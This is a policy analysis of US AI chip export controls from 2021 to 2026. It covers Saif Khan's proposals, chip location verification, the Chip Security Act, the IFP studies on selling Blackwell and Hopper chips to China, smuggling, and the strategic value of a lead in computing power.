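Khan wanted governments to refuse chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centers, human rights violators and companies working with the military, but to broadly allow exports for peaceful commercial uses. He did not want to damage China's wider economy, and he thought a general ban could irreparably harm American chipmakers. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with the $15 billion a year China spent subsidizing its own industry.

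The targeted bans would cost the industry little. The US Defense Department uses less than 1% of the world's chips, and Khan assumed that China's military uses a similarly small share. But that small share would also make the bans hard to enforce, because if civilian sales continue, diverting a few shipments may be enough to supply the military.

### From Khan's proposal to compute governance

Khan took his theory of leverage from international relations. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe had argued that an import becomes strategic when a few foreign suppliers control it, neither supply nor demand responds much to price, and the buyer needs a continuing flow. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had described "weaponized interdependence", in which a state with authority over the central points of a global network uses them to cut off adversaries. Khan wrote that AI chips fit both accounts. Both theories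 concern power between states and include no standard for judging whether an AI system is safe.

Sastry and colleagues share Khan's starting point, that hardware is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They add that compute is easy to measure and that large data centers are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts. They also apply the idea beyond exports, to safety reporting by domestic AI companies and to subsidized computing for poorer countries.

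Sastry and colleagues extend Khan's scheme most usefully by suggesting ways to monitor and restrict chips after they are sold. Network traffic can help to distinguish clusters that train models, which mostly read data stored on site, from clusters that serve customers, which constantly exchange data over the internet. Chips could also keep encrypted logs of their work for a developer to show inspectors. They also consider chips that communicate at full speed only within a small approved group. A buyer could use these chips for ordinary business but could not efficiently join thousands together to train a frontier model. This would fit Khan's aim of keeping civilian trade open, but Sastry and colleagues call such built-in enforcement highly speculative. They also warn that monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets and concentrate power in governments, risks that Khan's short proposal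 does not discuss.

Sastry and colleagues' citations show that they drew on Khan only to a limited extent. They cite his 2020 report with Mann on the efficiency of AI chips, and his Brookings paper with Flynn when giving examples of policies that make compute harder for certain countries to get, but not the 2021 brief. Their proposed international registry of AI chips resembles Khan's sales reports, but they cite later authors for it. They name Tim Hwang, who wrote about computing power and AI in 2018, as one of the first to highlight the importance of compute.

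### Checking where the chips are

A sales report goes out of date when the buyer resells the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a market where a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and server makers are not liable for what resellers do unless they know of a planned diversion. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a facility with non-working copies of the missing servers, complete with serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

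Several recent proposals would have the chip itself help to prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

$$d \leq \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The proof fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from a device nearby.

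Signals take indirect routes, which makes the estimates imprecise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining the delays from several servers, and notes that chips near the border of a restricted country need unusually accurate readings. The method also shows little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that the method would take two to four years to introduce. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald included it among measures that could be ready in about a year.

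The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The Commerce Department could choose among inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

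The bill may be weaker than the technology allows. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 mentions "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them. That version also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of its annual defense legislation.

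Foster wants to go further and require a license to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the license before the chip could connect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly proposes chips that need regular cryptographic authorization to keep working.

It is still easier to check where chips are than how they are used. For checking location, Avellar and Grunewald rate timed replies and on-site inspections as highly effective. For checking use, they rate comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business as low, and auditing how much compute cloud companies provide to each customer as medium. Khan's scheme depends on knowing how chips are used, because it permits sales to China and forbids only certain purposes.

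### Rivalry between states and the safety of AI

Keeping chips from a rival does not by itself make anyone's AI safe. Khan's reporting requirement covers sales to countries of concern, so a company in California could train a dangerous system without triggering it. Denying chips to a careless rival might give other developers more time for safety work, but they could instead use it to extend their lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that if the United States treats AI chips like fissile material, China may do so too. That would improve safety only if both countries also restrained themselves.

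Domestic rules can fill part of this gap. The 2023 executive order required American companies to notify the government of their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Avellar and Grunewald argue that methods developed to catch smugglers could later be used to verify international agreements on AI. Sastry and colleagues note that wrong estimates of Soviet missile strength created pressure for an American buildup. They think reliable information about compute could prevent similar mistakes, although in some cases it could intensify a race. A verified international agreement would require the United States to accept checks on its own chips, which Khan does not propose.

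Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented." It points to smuggling through third countries and to DeepSeek's efficient models, but accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' compute. It recommends combining compute thresholds for training, limits on who can run powerful models and at what scale, and checks on cloud customers.

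Khan's scheme already had several layers, with controls on chips, designs, cloud services and chipmaking tools. Two of the layers that Chatham House recommends also work through compute, so its argument counts more against relying on chip export controls alone than against compute governance. Avellar and Grunewald note that an imperfect control can still be useful if it makes evasion more expensive.

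But several of these layers can fail at once. A Chinese developer that trains its own model on smuggled chips in its own data center avoids American training thresholds, access limits and cloud checks. Only controls built into the chips would still apply.

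## The shift toward restricting chips and data centers

Khan's 2021 proposal allowed Chinese companies to buy AI chips unless officials had a reason to refuse a particular buyer or purpose. The United States dropped that default in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China. It later partly loosened the restrictions, then extended them to data centers in other countries. Khan was a government official for some of this period, and by 2025 he favored much broader limits on chip sales than he had proposed as a researcher.

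### US rules from 2022 to 2026

In September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The controls that followed in October restricted sales of advanced GPUs to anyone in China. They covered every such GPU in the world because they relied on the foreign direct product rule, as Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains. Khan had wanted to reserve that rule for major security risks.

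The Commerce Department updated the controls in October 2023. That December Khan, then a senior adviser to the Commerce Secretary, told a House committee in his *Statement of Saif Khan* (2023) that the update aimed to limit "the proliferation and development of next generation models" as well as military AI. He also described a planned rule that would make cloud companies check their customers, much as he had proposed in 2021. His Institute for Progress biography describes him as the Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy and notes that his White House post covered semiconductors and AI, but it gives no dates. These jobs put him close to the rules, but he did not claim in his testimony to have written any of them, and the biography does not credit him with any.

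In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. One purpose was to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block. Khan's early papers focused on particular buyers in rival countries, whereas this rule would have influenced where friendly countries and companies could build data centers. The Trump administration called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

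On December 8, 2025, the administration said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for China. The government planned to take a 25% fee on the sales. It also limited Chinese purchases to half the volume of American ones. Phillips-Robins, in AI Frontiers, thinks this cap is probably too generous.

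The next major rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, tightened the controls again by closing much of the cloud loophole that Khan had described almost six years earlier. BIS, the Commerce bureau that issued the rule, says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it (BIS 2026). Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes.

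An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 30% of their peak speed, those chips would take about 14 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order. The new rule therefore covers data centers far too small to train a frontier model. It also adds together the computing power of linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading one Chinese customer's work across several sites.

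Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that data centers already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely transit points for diversion, but exempts companies based in the United States if they file monthly reports. The data center requirement exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, but no other civilian uses. Khan had wanted cloud companies to ask large customers what they planned to do, but this rule depends mainly on where the customer is headquartered.

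### The Blackwell study

Khan returned to chip sales in October 2025, before the H200 decision. Nvidia was reportedly designing the B30A, a reduced version of its best Blackwell-generation chip, for the Chinese market. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, by Adamson, Khan, Tao Burga and Tim Fist (2025), estimated how sales would affect the American lead in computing power.

The B30A would have half the speed and memory bandwidth of the B300, Nvidia's flagship, at about half the price. A Chinese company could simply buy twice as many. It would spend about 1.1 times as much on servers, twice as much on networking and 0.8 times as much on energy. Those items make up 71%, 19% and 10% of the cost of a cluster, so the total would be:

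$$0.71 \times 1.1 + 0.19 \times 2.0 + 0.10 \times 0.8 = 1.24$$

A Chinese developer would therefore pay about a quarter more for the same performance, an extra cost that state subsidies could cover.

To compare the United States and China, Adamson and colleagues converted all AI chips into B300 equivalents. They derived Nvidia's 2025 production from its revenue and prices, then assumed that the total number of Nvidia B300 equivalents in use would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, which implies 4.34 million new ones. Nvidia was using 63% of TSMC's capacity for the advanced packaging that AI chips need, so they divided by 0.63 to get 6.89 million for all American chip designers. For China, they averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output and added 50% for other companies, which gave 167,000. They assumed that American buyers would get three quarters of the American-designed chips that did not go to China.

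The study has nine scenarios. In those with elastic supply, chipmakers produce extra chips for China, while in those with inelastic supply, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers.

| American-designed chips that China gets in 2026 | US lead, elastic supply | US lead, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 times | 31 times |
| 4% of all, through smuggling | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
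| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 45% of all companies' planned output | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

The study's text gives 31% for the elastic case in the last row, but only 45% reproduces its ratio.

The 26% is Nvidia's share of revenue from China before the 2022 controls. With elastic supply, this scenario works out in millions of B300 equivalents as:

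$$\frac{0.75 \times 6.89}{0.26 \times 4.34 + 0.167} = \frac{5.17}{1.30} \approx 4.0$$

If supply is inelastic, the 1.13 million chips sold to China come out of the 6.89 million, and the lead falls from 4.0 to 3.3. The amount China buys changes the result much more. If it rises from 26% of Nvidia's output to 45% of the whole industry's, the lead falls from 4.0 to 1.6 even with elastic supply. Doubling the estimate of China's own production only reduces the lead from 4.0 to 3.5.

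The 31-fold lead is much less robust, because it comes from dividing a large number by a small and uncertain one. If Chinese production were twice as high, the lead would be about 15-fold. Smuggling at the assumed rate would bring China 276,000 B300 equivalents, more than the study estimates Chinese factories will make. The ratios also count only chips made in 2026, not those already in use, and leave out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adamson and colleagues estimate that the existing American lead in AI supercomputing capacity is only about fivefold.

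They concluded that the United States should not sell the B30A. They still wanted tighter controls on chipmaking tools, including a ban on all immersion lithography tools for China, and better enforcement of the limits on high-bandwidth memory. Khan thus kept his original policy on tools and rejected large sales of the chips. CNAS found that chip production became a binding constraint in 2026, so the inelastic column probably describes that year better.

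### The Hopper study

President Trump decided against selling the B30A, and the debate moved to the H200, a chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, by the same four authors (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), came out on December 7, the day before the administration announced its approval of H200 sales.

The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China, and about a third more powerful than Huawei's best chip at the time. An H200 cluster that matched a B300 training cluster would cost about 50% more. Khan and colleagues reused the nine scenarios but assumed that Chinese spending would buy only 70% as much computing power as it would with Blackwell chips, and that China would smuggle in some Blackwells.

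They gave each result as a range because a chip's speed can depend on the number format it uses. A B300 calculates three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while an H200 cannot calculate in 4 bits. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would lead by 21 times if everyone used 8-bit numbers. About 70% of American compute can benefit from the 4-bit format, which would multiply the American total by 2.4 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3) and raise the lead to 49 times after rounding. In late 2025, though, developers were not known to use the extra speed to train large models.

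Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the American lead to between 1.3 and 4.0 times with 8-bit numbers and between 2.1 and 6.7 times with 4-bit numbers, though the study's summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure. Khan and colleagues concluded that selling H200s would do less damage than selling B30As but would still remove most of that advantage. Their estimates don't include a volume limit, so they overstate the effect of the policy the administration adopted if officials enforce its cap.

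### Why Khan's position changed

In 2021, when Khan warned that broad chip controls could irreparably harm American chipmakers, China accounted for 24% of Nvidia's revenue and 26% of AMD's. Neither IFP study discusses this warning or explains why he moved away from it.

The studies answer one of Khan's earlier arguments, that chip sales to China take customers away from Chinese fabs. Adamson and colleagues write that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in any case, because China lacks the chipmaking tools. They also expect Beijing to create demand for Huawei by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. American chips would then add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei.

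This is less of a reversal of his 2020 position than it appears. He and Flynn had opposed imposing broad chip limits before controls on chipmaking tools had worked, and according to the 2025 study, those controls caused Huawei's shortage. But in 2021 he wanted civilian sales to continue even if the tool controls succeeded, so their success doesn't explain his change on that point.

The market probably explains part of the shift, though this is inference. Analysts expected Nvidia to take in $206.6 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, when its best chips were already off limits to China. A company with more orders than it can fill loses little by giving up one country's business. Khan's measure of danger had also changed. The 2021 brief mainly concerned military and repressive uses, which justified treating a shopping website differently from an army. The 2025 studies treat a country's total computing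 power as a strategic asset, because it determines how many experiments, AI companies and running models the country can support. On that view, chips for civilian use also narrow the American lead.

His 2021 warning could still prove right in the long run. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the controls limited China's access to advanced equipment but also reduced American firms' market share and the revenue they need for research. The boom in AI spending has hidden these losses at Nvidia.

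### Would chip sales slow Chinese substitution?

Mostly other people now argue for selling chips to China, but their case closely resembles the one Khan and Flynn made in 2020. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that sales take money from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research and keep Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. It opposes the 25% fee because a higher price weakens all three effects. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) likewise warns that cutting China off would push it to build its own chip industry faster.

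There is little sign that selling advanced chips to China leads it to abandon its own chip industry. Chinese regulators stopped companies from buying Nvidia's H20 after Washington had approved its sale. According to the Institute for Progress study of Hopper chips, the Chinese government also pressed DeepSeek to use Huawei's hardware, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run even though it owned Nvidia chips. A government willing to accept that setback is unlikely to give up on domestic chips because better foreign ones are on sale.

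The early response to the H200 was similar. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China did not want the chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that China might reject them and hold out for Blackwells. In December 2026, *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, still described Beijing as trying to forgo American chips. This reluctance weakens both the case for sales and the alarm about them, because chips that China refuses to buy neither keep it dependent nor narrow the compute gap.

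Chinese AI companies prefer American chips. According to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, they trained 100 of the 103 models they created in one year on American hardware. This dependence continued through years of export controls, so it did not require unrestricted sales.

If Beijing did allow large purchases, imports could far exceed China's own chip production. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites an IFP estimate that China would buy more than two million H200s in a year without restrictions. Measured by TPP, that is about 530,000 B300 equivalents, or three times the 2026 production that Adamson and colleagues assumed for China. Phillips-Robins proposes a compromise in which the United States sells only chips that match the best ones widely available from Chinese companies. American firms could then compete for Chinese customers without giving them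 better hardware than they can get at home. But these sales would still add to China's total computing power, since Chinese factories cannot meet demand.

### Smuggling and rented computing

Smugglers and companies have evaded export controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Adamson and colleagues report that Huawei illicitly had TSMC make 2.9 million of its processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, through 2024. That was enough for about 290,000 B300 equivalents, or well over a year of the Chinese production they forecast. The foundry rules that the United States introduced in January 2025 make such illicit manufacturing harder to repeat.

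Chinese customers could rent American computing power without smuggling chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, on the Entity List along with six other firms in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group reports that officials had delayed the listing for months. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, want legislators to close such loopholes. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, prefers targeted enforcement, because sweeping new limits could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. Both papers support stopping illegal diversion. The Rhodium analysts call better enforcement a prerequisite for any coherent policy, including one that allows more sales.

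### What a lead in computing power is worth

A lead in computing power does not bring an equal lead in AI's other inputs. Adamson and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek matched the efficiency of its American competitors in 2025, and that China produces more science and engineering PhD graduates than the United States and can generate several times as much electricity.

DeepSeek's efficiency does not show that chips are unimportant, because Chinese developers have had access to American ones. Besides the Nvidia chips it owned, DeepSeek could use Blackwells through cloud services, according to the Institute for Progress study of Hopper chips. Rented computing may explain part of what Chinese labs have achieved, and the November rule could show how much they depend on it. Adamson and colleagues note that Chinese technology companies repeatedly name a shortage of AI chips as their greatest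 bottleneck. A country with less compute can have a model nearly as good but be unable to serve as many users or run as many experiments.

The value of a larger compute lead depends partly on when very powerful AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that strict controls make sense mainly if superintelligence is near, and that otherwise American companies lose a huge market for little benefit. The article also claimed that AI progress had reached a plateau. Progress has continued since, so that claim no longer supports looser controls, but the argument that the case for strict controls depends on timing still holds.

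Rhodium Group's scenarios show why timing matters. Strict enforcement, including an end to H200 sales, would give the United States 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, compared with about seven times if Washington let them rent through American cloud companies. By 2030, the outcome depends heavily on Chinese factories:

| US policy | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
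|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |

For any given rate of Chinese growth, strict controls produce a larger American lead. But advocates of sales believe that strict controls make Chinese production grow faster. If they are right, strict controls should be compared at fast Chinese growth and rentals at slow growth, and the lead in 2030 is fivefold in both cases. The United States would then have given up revenue in exchange for a larger lead in the next few years.

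That trade could be worthwhile if those years are decisive. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over AI systems that build their own successors without human help, which are not yet possible but may be near. Some people, including leaders at the AI company Anthropic, think the first country to develop them could gain a lasting lead. They also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows too. Others, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, expect the effects to be gradual. If they are right, the growth of China's own chip industry matters more than the size of the lead in 2027.
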